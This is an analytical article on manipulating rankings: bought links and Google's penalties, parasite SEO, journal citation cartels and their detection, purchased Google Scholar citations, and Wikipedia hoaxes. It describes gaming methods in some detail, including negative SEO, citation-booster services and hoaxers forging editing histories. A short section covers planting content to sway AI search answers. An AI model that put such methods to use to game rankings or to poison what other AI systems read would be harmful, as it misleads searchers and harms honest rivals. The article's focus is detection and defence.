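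According to a second exhibit posted by the U.S. Department of Justice, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google uses more than 100 raw signals, and PageRank still contributes to those that measure quality. Nayak recalled that Google had judged quality partly by how many documents linked to a page, until advertisers built huge sites of worthless articles to attract traffic. Kim said these content farms paid students 50 cents an article. Google had to develop new signals in response.

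It is also unclear from Nayak's account how much of this protection reaches AI answers. Google's Gemini app can base its responses on results from FastSearch, which uses a model called RankEmbed to compare the meaning of a query with that of each document, along with other signals not named in the notes.

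## J.C. Penney's bought links and Google's penalties

A spammer who gains nothing by creating pages can still pay for links on other people's pages. Page and his coauthors had expected the price to keep this under control. David Segal's *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*, published in the *New York Times* in February 2011, gave evidence that it hadn't. The article investigated the American department store chain J.C. Penney.

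### How Penney reached the top

For months, including the 2010 holiday season, Penney's website was at or near the top of Google's results for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs", "skinny jeans", "furniture" and dozens of other terms. A search for "Samsonite carry on luggage" returned Penney ahead of Samsonite's own site. Many large retailers wanted to rank for these terms, whereas Google bombs had worked best on obscure phrases. Segal cited an estimate that the first result received 34% of the traffic from a search, about twice as much as the second.

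The *Times* asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist at Blue Fountain Media in New York, to find out how Penney did it. Pierce used Open Site Explorer, a tool that lists the links pointing to a site. He found that 2,015 pages with phrases such as "casual dresses", "evening dresses" or "little black dress" linked directly to Penney's main page for dresses. Most of the sites had nothing to do with clothes. One was about nuclear engineering, another about casinos and a third about property in Bulgaria. Some seemed abandoned apart from the links.

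Segal concluded that someone had paid to place the links, but didn't establish who or how much. Penney said it hadn't authorized the links or known about them, and it fired its search consultants, SearchDex.

Other people ran these sites, so the links were bought leakage. As in a Google bomb, Google also used the links' clickable words to judge what the linked page was about. Those words also exposed the scheme, because anyone who found a link for black dresses at the bottom of a page about nuclear engineering could see that something was wrong.

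Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, confirmed that the links broke Google's rules. On the evening of February 9, Google began a manual action, a penalty its staff apply to a particular site. At 7 p.m. Penney was still first for "Samsonite carry on luggage" and "living room furniture". By 9 p.m. it was 71st and 68th, respectively. Its average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 on February 1 to 52 on February 10. An algorithm change had already lowered the average to 4 by February 8, but most of the fall came with the manual action.

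The penalty was severe, but it came after the holiday season. Google had caught Penney's site breaking its rules three times before, most recently in November 2010. Each time, it lowered the site's results but didn't check later whether the violations continued. A company that expects to keep its rank through the busiest shopping months may decide that buying links is worth the risk of a later penalty. Penney said only 7% of its site's traffic came from unpaid search results, which, if true, limited both its gain from the links and its potential loss from a penalty.

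### Nofollow

Six years earlier, Google had acted against spammers who, at almost no cost, were filling blog comment sections with links to their own sites. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced nofollow, an attribute in a link's code that tells search engines to give the link no credit. Blog software could add it automatically to every link a visitor posted. WordPress, LiveJournal, Blogger and others agreed to support it, as did the search engines Yahoo! and MSN Search. Google stressed that the attribute didn't count against the linked site, so nobody could use it to harm a competitor.

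Nofollow reduced what a spammer gained from a comment but didn't make posting one any harder. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, was optimistic that it could help but noted Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would keep posting in case they reached an undefended site. Pilgrim seems to have been right. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* reported that most comments on Google's own blog for site owners had been off-topic or spam. Although nofollow didn't stop the posting, it could still prevent the links from improving a site's ranking.

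Google later applied the same idea to advertising. Its current spam policies let a site sell links if it marks them with "nofollow" or "sponsored". But a buyer who wants a higher rank will pay for an unmarked link. Nofollow therefore protects site owners who don't want spam, but does little when the owner is selling the links, as in the Penney case.

### Penguin and harm to rivals

In April 2012 Google launched Penguin, an algorithm that lowered the rankings of sites it flagged as breaking Google's rules. Google expected it to affect about 3% of queries, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Launches "Penguin Update" Targeting Webspam In Search Results*. A company could now lose its rank for buying links even if no newspaper or Google employee had noticed them. Google updated the list of affected sites only periodically, so a site that removed its bad links could stay demoted until the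 next update.

Penalties for bad links create a new problem, because a site's owner doesn't control who links to it. A competitor can buy bad links to a site to lower its rank and let the owner take the blame, which wouldn't work if Google merely ignored the links. Search marketers call this negative SEO (search engine optimization). Google can't easily tell who bought the links, since they look the same either way and an honest company would deny buying them, just as Penney did.

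Google's help page became less reassuring over time. Kaye, writing for the marketing agency Brafton, reported that it first said there was "nothing a competitor can do" to harm a site's ranking, then changed this to "almost nothing". Search Engine Land's *Google's New Stance On Negative SEO* noted that after Penguin, Google said only that it "works hard to prevent" such harm.

It's unclear how often competitors managed to hurt a site's ranking by pointing spam links at it. In a 2012 comment on one of Google's announcements, a site manager said that someone had pointed 1,000 spam links at four of the site's pages, and that daily visitors fell from 80,000 to 40,000 when Penguin launched. Nobody verified this, and the manager couldn't know whether Penguin had demoted the site because of those links or for another reason.

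Cutts said that people talked about negative SEO far more than they attempted it, and that the vast majority of cases he had examined "didn't hold up", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts*. He could see data that site owners couldn't, though he also had a reason to reassure them. He argued that attackers can't predict a link's effect and might end up helping the target. This uncertainty does deter attackers, but only while Google keeps its methods secret.

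Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (October 2012) introduced a tool that let site owners upload a text file listing pages or whole domains whose links Google should disregard. Google told them to try to get the links removed first, and said owners who hadn't received a warning about unnatural links generally didn't need the tool.

Victims still had to notice the bad links and sort them from the good ones. The disavow tool also made penalties less frightening for people who had bought links themselves. Several commenters pointed out that a spammer could build links, benefit from them until Google objected, and then disavow them. Another thought it was "genius" to get spammers to send in lists of the sites they had spammed.

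In September 2016, Gary Illyes of Google's search ranking team announced that Penguin now "devalues spam" instead of affecting the ranking of the whole site. Penguin also began running continuously, so a site could recover soon after Google next visited its pages.

An invented example shows how the change affected incentives. Suppose a shop earns $100,000 a month from search, and Google would demote it for $2,000 worth of bad links, halving that income. The risk of losing $50,000 a month strongly deters a dishonest owner from buying the links, but it also lets a rival inflict that loss for $2,000. If Google ignores the links instead, whoever bought them loses only the $2,000. The change therefore removed much of the deterrent but made attacking rivals mostly pointless. Because a failed attempt costs only the price of the links, spammers can keep trying, so ignoring bad links works only if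 Google recognizes most of them.

The risk to rivals remained because Google kept manual actions. Under its current policies, a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or drop out of the results.

### Renting space on a reputable site

A spammer can pay a trusted site to publish an entire page instead of just links. This works because Google generally presumes that a page is as good as the other pages on its domain. A page of payday loan offers on a respected newspaper's site therefore starts with some of the newspaper's reputation. Marketers call this parasite SEO, and Google called it site reputation abuse. A spammer can also buy an expired domain name. Google's examples include casino content on an elementary school's former site.

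Google announced policies against both practices in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). Some hosts then pointed to licensing deals, partial ownership or other involvement in the content. That November, Google replied in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that no amount of involvement mattered if the purpose was to exploit the host's ranking.

Google's guidance on moving penalized pages shows that it objected to their borrowed reputation, and that the same pages could stay online without it. Moving them to another part of the same site didn't solve the problem, and moving them to a different established site could create the same problem there. Moving them to a new domain with no reputation was much less likely to cause trouble. Google also had systems that treated very different sections of a site as separate sites, which removed the borrowed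 reputation without a penalty.

In January 2025, Google began enforcing its site reputation abuse rule in Europe. Four press associations objected that April in a joint statement, the European Publishers Council's *European Press Publishers Call for EC Measures Against Google's "Site Reputation Abuse"*. They complained that Google penalized sites for working with outside companies, regardless of the content's quality or how closely editors supervised it. They reported sharp falls in rankings in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and Italy, but gave no figures. They said many publishers were keeping quiet for fear of retaliation. They also passed on lawyers' warnings that freelance journalism could become invisible, though under Google's guidance freelance work alone didn't break the rule.

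On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology platforms treat businesses that depend on them. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels opens probe into Google 'demoting' some publishers in search results* (2025), the Commission thought the policy appeared to affect a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. A violation could cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

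Google called the investigation misguided in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam*, and said a German court had already dismissed a similar claim. Google gave the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content. Readers mistake the lender's content for the website's own, and Google's systems rank it as if it were.

The next day, the trade association News Media Europe responded with *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google's anti-spam policy* (2025), which rewrote Google's post from the publishers' side. In this version, a struggling newspaper makes money from its reputation to pay for its reporting. The two sides therefore more or less agreed that publishers were selling their reputation, but disagreed about whether they may do so and whether Google should decide.

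Google gave way in August 2026, when manual actions for this practice stopped affecting results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), according to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). For those users, Google may instead rank the rented section independently of the rest of the site. A Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" (Reuters, *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, 2026), while Google described the change as an adjustment to enforcement. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe*, this was the first time the effect of a Google spam policy depended on the searcher's location.

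The European arrangement resembles the 2016 version of Penguin, since it removes the unearned advantage without adding a punishment. But it may work slowly, because a separated section loses the main site's ranking signals only as Google's systems learn over time to rank it by itself. Someone who rents the space for a short campaign could finish before that happens, and the publisher has little to lose by renting it out again.

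Google also changed the test it applies everywhere. Its reviewers now ask whether the host provided enough input or editorial oversight to make the content part of the site, although Google had said in 2024 that such involvement made no difference. They consider the page's design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears on other sites, with no single factor being decisive.

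Google would probably accept a newspaper's coupon section if the newspaper selected the offers and took responsibility for them. Outside Europe, it would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil that a business publication had copied from an online marketplace and did not link to from its own menus. A spammer can easily add a byline and match the site's design, but getting an editor to take real responsibility for the page should be harder, at least at a publication that values its reputation.

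### The 2026 rule on AI answers

On May 15, 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to AI answers. According to Search Engine Land's comparison of the two versions, the old definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", which include AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land (2026) pointed out that Google had introduced no new rules and was applying its existing ones to AI answers.

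The wording matters because AI Overviews often use sources that don't appear in the ordinary search results, so a page can influence an AI answer without ranking highly. Under the old definition, a company that filled the web with pages praising its product could have argued that it wasn't trying to rank any of them.

The punishment is still a lower rank or removal from the results. That seriously threatens a company that depends on Google for customers, including one that pays for generative engine optimization (GEO). It hardly matters to somebody who praises a product in a forum from a disposable account, because that person has no site to lose. Nofollow cancels the credit from a link in such a post, but an AI system that reads the page can still repeat the text around the link. Google's rule also covers only Google Search, so other companies' chatbots and agents need their own defenses.

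Penalties for manipulating AI answers could also bring back the problem that Penguin created. If Google demotes a company when praise for it has been planted across the web, a competitor could plant that praise to get the company demoted. Google doesn't explain on its policy page how its reviewers would tell who planted the praise.

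## Citation cartels in academic journals

Editors of academic journals have traded citations much as website owners trade links. A citation cartel is a group of journals or authors that cite one another to raise their citation scores. For journals, the most important score is the impact factor, which many institutions treat as a sign of quality. A high impact factor attracts authors and readers and lets a publisher charge higher fees.

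### How one review can move an impact factor

The impact factor is an average over two years of a journal's output. For 2010 it is:

citations made in 2010 to anything the journal published in 2008 and 2009 ÷ number of articles and reviews it published in 2008 and 2009

Thomson Reuters used to publish these figures every year in its *Journal Citation Reports*, which Clarivate has owned since 2016.

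Suppose a journal published 100 articles over the two years and they received 200 citations, which gives an impact factor of 2. One review that cites each article once would raise it to 3. References to older articles would add nothing. Unlike PageRank, the impact factor gives every citation the same weight, so the review would have the same effect in an obscure journal, as long as the index covers that journal.

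Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, found a citation cartel and described it in The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing. The impact factor of the medical journal *Cell Transplantation* had risen from 3.482 in 2006 to 6.204 in 2010. Much of the rise came from citations in two reviews published in 2010, in journals that had not cited the journal before.

| Journal that published the review | References in all | To *Cell Transplantation*, 2008–09 | To the publishing journal, 2008–09 |
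|---|---|---|---|
| *Medical Science Monitor* | 490 | 445 | 44 |
| *The Scientific World Journal* | 124 | 96 | 26 |

Only three of the 614 references were to work published elsewhere. Three of the first review's four authors sat on *Cell Transplantation*'s editorial board, including its founding editor. Two of those three also wrote the second review.

Davis calculated that the impact factor would have been 4.082 without these 541 citations. His figures imply that the journal had 255 countable articles and 1,582 citations, so the 445 citations in the first review alone added about 1.75 points. *Medical Science Monitor* charged $1,100 to publish a paper, or about $2.50 for each of those 445 citations. The references also far outnumbered the countable articles, so many presumably went to items such as editorials, which the formula doesn't count as articles even though it counts citations to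 them.

The journals that published the reviews gained citations too, much as two spammers can both gain by connecting their link farms. The editors did this again in 2011, with two reviews that cited *Cell Transplantation* another 196 times.

Davis noticed the scheme because of a scientist's tip and a table of citations between journals that showed very large numbers after a long string of zeros. Thomson Reuters replied under his article that it had spotted the pattern after releasing the 2010 figures and had already contacted the editors. It was developing a test for all of the more than 10,000 journals it ranked. Later that year it suspended three of the four journals, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Visualizing Citation Cartels* (2016). Retraction Watch (2012) reported that two papers had been retracted and linked the retractions to the exclusion of *The Scientific World Journal*.

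A commenter who had reviewed papers for *Medical Science Monitor* disputed the journal's guilt and called it a victim. The commenter said that two independent reviewers had approved the first paper, that peer review had cut the second one's references from 519 to 154, and that the journal had asked for nothing in return. The commenter also complained that Thomson Reuters had never said how many citations were too many. Suspension also hurts uninvolved authors. One wrote that they would lose 60 points toward a promotion if a journal lost its impact factor.

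### The Brazilian journals

In June 2013 Thomson Reuters suspended four Brazilian journals for a similar exchange. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, named them as *Clinics*, *Jornal Brasileiro de Pneumologia*, *Revista da Associação Médica Brasileira* and *Acta Ortopédica Brasileira*. From 2009, Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva of *Clinics* and several other editors had published articles containing hundreds of references to papers in one another's journals.

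Rocha-e-Silva admitted that the aim was to raise impact factors. He argued that the government had left the journals little choice, a defense that *Nature* reported and Retraction Watch summarized in *Journal retracts two papers after being caught manipulating citations*. Government agencies relied heavily on impact factors when they evaluated graduate programs, so few scientists were willing to publish in Brazilian journals. "We've been caught wrong-footed," he said, according to Inside Higher Ed.

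The trap he described is real, since a journal with a low impact factor struggles to attract the papers that would raise it. But the scheme helped only the journals that took part and made other Brazilian journals look worse by comparison. The suspension was to last only until 2014, but Rocha-e-Silva lost his job as editor, and *Clinics* retracted several of the articles. In a notice quoted by Retraction Watch, the journal described one of them as an inadequate review with "no original results".

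### Finding groups that cite each other too much

About ten years before the *Cell Transplantation* case, Thomson Reuters started penalizing journals for citing themselves too often. That gave editors who wanted more citations a reason to get them from a partner journal instead. According to Times Higher Education's *Journal citation cartels on the rise* (2013), the company only began screening for citation exchanges between journals, which it calls citation stacking, in 2012. A year later, it excluded 37 more journals, 14 of them for stacking.

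The current test looks at pairs of journals, a donor that gives citations and a recipient that gets them. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) gives two figures for each pair. In one pair, 31% of the citations counted in the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*'s impact factor came from *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution*, and 83% of all the donor's citations to the recipient were to papers from the two years that count toward the impact factor. The second figure is useful because authors who cite a journal for its content usually need some of its older papers too. Both journals lost their impact factors, so being a donor is also risky.

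A cartel can have more than two members, though, and journals in the same field cite one another heavily for good reasons. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, tried to allow for this with a method they named CIDRE. It first sorts journals into blocks that roughly match research fields. It then estimates how many citations one journal should give another by multiplying three numbers:

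- the first journal's share of all the citations its field gives
- the second journal's share of all the citations its field receives
- the number of citations from the first field to the second

If both journals belong to a field with 8,000 internal citations, and their shares are 5% and 2%, the expected number of citations from one to the other is 0.05 × 0.02 × 8,000, or 8. A count of 10 could easily arise by chance, but a count of 60 is unlikely to. CIDRE keeps a link between two journals only if the number of citations is statistically excessive and more than half of all citations from one journal to the other are to papers from the previous two years.

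CIDRE then looks for groups, starting with every journal. A journal stays in if at least 15% of the citations it gives, or at least 15% of those it receives, are excessive ones exchanged with other journals still in the group. CIDRE removes the journals that fail this test and recalculates until no more drop out. Each connected group that remains counts as anomalous if it contains more than 50 of these excessive citations.

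Kojaku and colleagues ran CIDRE on 48,821 journals and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019, averaging four journals each. They compared these with 22 groups that the owners of *Journal Citation Reports* had suspended. CIDRE found 12 of the 22, 10 of them before the owners did. Three standard methods for finding communities in networks found none, because they mostly pick out research fields.

CIDRE missed some groups because the database often lacked retracted papers. When the researchers put two retracted papers back, CIDRE detected one of the groups it had missed. A detector that relies on a database with retracted papers removed can therefore lack evidence of past manipulation.

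### Honest groups that look like cartels

Most of the journal groups CIDRE found had never been penalized. In 93 of these 159 groups, a single paper or author accounted for more than a fifth of the internal citations, and in another 26, the journals shared at least one editor. Neither pattern proves wrongdoing. For example, the *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes a yearly bibliography of work on Romantic literature, and the one for 2015 had 40 pages of references. Removing its citations would cut the impact factors of seven literary journals by at least 57%.

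This bibliography, a long list of recent papers from a handful of journals, looks very much like the reviews that helped *Cell Transplantation*. Literary journals receive so few citations that an honest list can more than double a journal's impact factor, and a specialty too small to form its own block will look unusually close-knit. Kojaku and colleagues warned that geography, editors' tastes and ordinary reciprocity can also produce close-knit groups, and that their method shouldn't replace expert judgment.

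Davis (2016) suggested judging a suspicious paper by asking whether its authors needed citations that would be counted. In one suspended journal's case, he pointed out, the authors could have described their set of papers without citing each one, chosen papers from other years, or put the list in a footnote or appendix. A yearly bibliography has to cover recent work, but it too could go in an appendix, which would remove the distortion without anyone having to prove a motive.

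CIDRE also flagged the *International Journal of Surgery* in the 2019 data. Two other journals required case reports to cite a guideline that the *International Journal of Surgery* had published, and one of them shared 79 editors with it. Without these citations, its impact factor would have been 20% lower. Case report authors may well need a guideline, so each citation looks reasonable by itself.

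The practice continued for years. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon's publishing empire* (2026), citations to three guidelines by Riaz Agha, the journals' founder, accounted for 3.4 points of the *International Journal of Surgery*'s 2022 impact factor of 15.3. Agha didn't respond to Retraction Watch's requests for comment. Mario Malički, a Stanford researcher, supported broad requirements to cite guidelines because rankings could easily exclude those citations.

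A week after that investigation, Clarivate paused coverage of new papers from the journals, as Retraction Watch later reported. Retraction Watch (2026) also broke the news that their publisher, Wolters Kluwer, had dropped some of the requirements by April 2026. CIDRE's inventors had described the same arrangement more than five years earlier, so the delay was in getting someone to act on it.

One reader of the investigation proposed using the median number of citations per article instead of the average. That would work well here, because a guideline with a thousand citations would count no more than any other article above the median. It would do much less against a review like the one in *Medical Science Monitor*, which cited hundreds of papers and could have raised the median too.

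### Google Scholar and bought citations

A journal has to pass a review before Clarivate indexes it, so a forged citation can enter the index only if an accepted journal helps or is careless. Google Scholar indexes documents it finds across the web. Clarivate's index is therefore like a seed set, while Google Scholar is like PageRank's uniform jump, which gives any new page a little rank to pass on.

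*Ike Antkare one of the great stars in the scientific firmament* (Cyril Labbé, 2010) shows how an invented author could become one of the most highly cited modern scientists. For *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas also got false papers into Google Scholar's index, and the citation counts of researchers and journals jumped.

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, repeated the trick with ChatGPT. They generated 20 papers on fake news by an invented author at an invented university, had them cite only one another, and uploaded them to three sites that host papers without full peer review. Google Scholar soon credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, meaning that 19 of the papers had at least 19 citations each. Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 would produce those figures,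 although some of the citations counted were to papers that didn't exist. The author ranked 36th in the world on the subject of fake news.

One of the sites deleted the papers after two weeks, but their citations stayed on Google Scholar, so a forger could delete the evidence and still benefit from them.

The researchers then bought citations. They had traced some suspicious references to a company that offered an "H-index & Citations Booster" and charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. They paid $300, and all 50 arrived within 40 days, spread over five papers. Four of the five appeared in one special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry, although the papers discussed the politics of fake news. In two of the papers, the text didn't mention any entry in the reference list.

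Such citations matter because people use them to make decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed faculty at ten leading universities, and most respondents considered citation counts when evaluating candidates. Over 60% of those who did took the counts mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people responded, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Bought citations, like J.C. Penney's bought links, come from strangers, so tests for self-citation and mutual citation miss them. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed looking for citations that arrive in bulk. Their index is the largest number n for which n papers each cite the author at least n times. Five authors with very suspicious profiles scored between 23 and 45, while 99% of authors in a large database scored 12 or less. Because famous scientists can also score highly, the researchers multiplied the index by the share of an author's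 citations that came from those papers. No Nobel laureate then scored above 2, but four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5.

This catches heavy users better than occasional ones. If a researcher with 500 ordinary citations buys the $300 package and gets ten citations from each of five papers, the index is only 5 and the adjusted score is below 0.5. Looking for the seller works better, because sellers save effort by putting several customers' references into the same papers. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared reference lists across the journal that had cited their invented author, they found 11 suspicious authors whose papers were repeatedly cited together.

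Even then, it can be hard to tell who paid. In Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, the researchers who gained the most citations denied any involvement and said they had reported the articles themselves. An index that punished everyone who received fake citations would let people harm their rivals, just as Penguin's penalties might have done.

Google seems to have done little about citation manipulation. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, saw no sign of a response 15 years after the Ike Antkare hoax and almost a year after a cat named Larry became Google Scholar's most highly cited cat. The trade in citations has continued. ALPSP, a publishers' association, has described paper mills that sell guaranteed citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50.

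### Suppressed journals and highly cited mathematicians

Clarivate's main penalty is to withhold a journal's impact factor until the odd pattern stops. The number of journals affected has varied widely. Palmer (2013), in *Journals Guilty of Citation Inflation*, counted 66 in that year's list, then a record. There were 33 in 2020, three in 2022 and 17 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch (2024). The rise after 2022 was partly because Clarivate had added 7,200 journals to the rankings. In 2025 Clarivate suppressed 20 journals, 16 of them for excessive self-citation and four for stacking. Clarivate (2026) announced that June's edition covered 22,643 journals but did not say how many it had suppressed.

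These shares are tiny, which could mean that few journals cheat or that Clarivate acts only in blatant cases. The 2025 list fits the second explanation well, since every journal penalized for self-citation got at least 49% of its impact factor from citing itself. Clarivate also avoids accusing anyone. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch in 2024, "We do not presume a motive."

In 2025 Clarivate also stopped counting citations to and from retracted articles. This resembles Google's later version of Penguin, which ignored bad links instead of punishing the site. Excluding citations to retracted papers initially changed the figures of only 1% of journals, and none lost its impact factor as a result, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

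Clarivate publishes a separate list of Highly Cited Researchers, which named 6,802 people in November 2026, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Three JGU physicists among the world's most-cited researchers* (2026). The list starts from papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. Mathematics has caused particular trouble because it's a small field. Podlubny reported in *Clarivate returned Mathematics to the list of Highly Cited Researchers (HCR), but…* that a 2023 mathematics paper needed only 19 citations to count toward the 2025 list. At the $6 each that Ibrahim and colleagues paid, 19 citations would cost $114, provided they came from journals in Clarivate's index.

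Clarivate dropped mathematics from the list in 2023. David Pendlebury, its head of research analysis, said that one topic had come to dominate the category, with "all the markings of people gaming". The subject returned in November 2025 with 65 names, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025). By then Clarivate was checking every field for self-citation, group citation, retractions and implausibly high output. It excluded 2,400 researchers that year, up from 500 in 2022. It also asked Domingo Docampo, a mathematician, to test its choices with an algorithm that weighs each citation by the quality of its source, and the results matched.

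Podlubny thought the new list still had serious problems. In February 2026 he pointed out that nine of the 65 mathematicians were developers of the same software library. They had qualified through eight papers they wrote together, seven of which described new versions of the software. Mathematics has so few citations that one widely used program could fill a seventh of the list without anyone having to forge a citation.

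## Wikipedia hoaxes and circular sourcing

Wikipedia is easier to get into than Clarivate's index, because anyone with an account can add an article. To judge whether an article is true, volunteer editors can check whether it cites sources, whether other articles mention its subject and whether its author has a good record. Hoaxers have forged all of these. The hardest forgery to detect is circular sourcing, in which an outside source repeats a false claim from Wikipedia and someone then cites that source as evidence for the claim.

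### How long hoaxes last

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted after discussion. Trusted volunteers patrol new articles, checking 95% of them within a day. The researchers measured how long each hoax survived after patrol before somebody flagged it.

Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour and 92% within a day. But one in a hundred lasted more than a year, and the longer a hoax survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. A hoax that survived a day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. These figures cover only hoaxes that someone eventually found, so the real share of long-lived ones is probably higher. They also leave out false facts in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia has no way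 to tag a single fact as a hoax.

Most Wikipedia hoaxes have few readers. Among those that lasted at least a week, the median was 3 views a day, compared with 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. But 1% received 100 or more views a day, and 24 hoaxes had over 10,000 views in total. Hoaxes with more daily readers tended to be shorter-lived, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Heavy traffic is therefore weak evidence that somebody has checked an article.

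### What set hoaxes apart

Kumar and colleagues then picked out 301 successful hoaxes, which had passed patrol, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They compared these hoaxes with equal numbers of hoaxes caught at patrol, genuine articles, and genuine articles that editors had wrongly flagged.

| | Genuine | Genuine but wrongly flagged | Successful hoaxes | Hoaxes caught at patrol |
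|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 81 | 134 | 105 |
| Median links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Title already appeared in another article | about 60% | about 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

Successful hoaxes contained about as many links as genuine articles, while the genuine articles that editors wrongly flagged had few. Editors therefore seem to have relied partly on whether an article looked like a typical Wikipedia article. A hoaxer can easily imitate that look by linking to many real articles, just as a spammer can link to good pages.

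Mentions in other articles are harder to fake. People often write a Wikipedia article because existing ones already mention the subject, but nobody should have mentioned something a hoaxer has just invented. The timing of these mentions is even more informative than their number. Among genuine articles whose titles had been mentioned earlier, the first mention was more than a year old in 75% of cases and less than an hour old in under 5%. For successful hoaxes, the figures were 35% and 24%.

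Some hoaxers evidently planted the mentions themselves. Users who weren't logged in added 45% of the first mentions of successful hoaxes, compared with 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspected that hoaxers planted others through extra accounts, but couldn't confirm it. Their search matched any text identical to an article's title, so some mentions in every group were coincidences.

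To imitate a genuine subject's history, a hoaxer would have to plant mentions in other articles a year or more before creating the hoax article, using accounts with no visible connection to the one that creates it. Each mention would also give the other article's editors a chance to notice something odd.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how often the articles that a given article links to are linked to each other. If an article links to five others, those five form ten pairs, and if four of the pairs are linked, the article scores 0.4. Genuine articles tended to score higher than successful hoaxes, because a real subject usually belongs to a field whose articles already link to one another. A hoaxer can choose which articles to link to, but must also edit those articles to change the links between them.

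The author's record was another strong clue. Three-quarters of genuine articles came from authors registered for more than a year, and the median author of a genuine article had made at least 500 edits. Building such a record takes little money but a lot of time.

### People against the classifier

A classifier that combined all these features distinguished successful hoaxes from genuine articles with 92% accuracy on a test set that was half hoaxes. Hoaxes are much rarer on Wikipedia. If one article in 1,000 were a hoax and the classifier made mistakes 8% of the time, it would flag about 87 genuine articles for every hoax it found. It's therefore better suited to suggesting articles for people to check than to deleting them. Used this way, it found an article on Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, which had survived almost seven years.

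The researchers also showed paid raters 320 pairs of articles, with one successful hoax and one genuine article in each pair. Across the set, the hoaxes and genuine articles were similar in length, links and formatting. The raters had to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for the classifier on the same pairs.

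The classifier had information that the raters couldn't see, so the test doesn't show that software beats a person who checks. When the researchers limited the classifier to the articles' appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%, no better than guessing. Nearly all its success came from the author's record, the earlier mentions and the links among other articles. The raters tended to suspect short articles with few links, and the hoaxes that fooled them most often were about 2.7 times as long as the ones they recognized most easily. An AI agent that judges a fetched page only by its text is in much the same position as the raters, and a language model can now write a long, well-formatted hoax at almost no cost.

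### Zhemao's Russian history

One editor of Chinese Wikipedia forged both the record and the surrounding articles. The novelist Yifan was looking for ideas when he read there about a great silver mine that never existed, in the real Russian town of Kashin. Supposedly, 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen had worked in the mine, and it had caused a series of wars between Moscow and the principality of Tver.

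An editor known as Zhemao invented it. According to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*, she created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more, writing several million words. She started in 2010 with false stories about a Chinese official and turned to Russian history in 2012. She mixed fact and fiction so thoroughly that Sixth Tone at first thought the town was fictional too, and had to publish a correction.

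Zhemao claimed to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history. She also controlled at least four other accounts, Sybil identities that vouched for one another. One posed as a doctoral student at Peking University. Another had a history going back to 2010, but she gained control of it only in 2019, so an account's age doesn't prove that the same person has always used it. Early in 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award for her work.

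She would probably have looked genuine by the measures that worked best in the English study. She had years of edits, and her invented subjects appeared in many articles because she had written those too. The veteran editor, John Yip, told VICE World News that her entries "were interconnected, creating a system that can exist on its own".

Her references were much weaker. Editors normally checked that an article had proper references and wasn't copied, but not whether obscure sources supported the text. When Yifan checked, he found that a footnote on medieval mining led to a paper about automated mining in the 21st century. He also consulted Russian speakers and found that some of the cited pages or editions didn't exist, according to the VICE report excerpted in Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*.

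Another clue for Yifan was that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same events were shorter than the Chinese ones or didn't exist, which made no sense if the mine was one of the largest in the world. Zhemao could fill Chinese Wikipedia with supporting articles, but she couldn't write in Russian. Checking a claim against an independent community's articles is a good test here, though it would wrongly cast doubt on subjects that only one language covers well.

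Yifan published his findings in June 2022. Volunteers went through Zhemao's contributions to nearly 300 articles, deleted most of those she had created and banned her accounts. In her apology, she said she was a housewife with a high-school education. She said she had used translation software to read her sources and filled the gaps from her imagination, then had to invent more to support what she had already made up. The hoax took her a decade. A language model could write as much in days, although it couldn't give a new account ten years of history.

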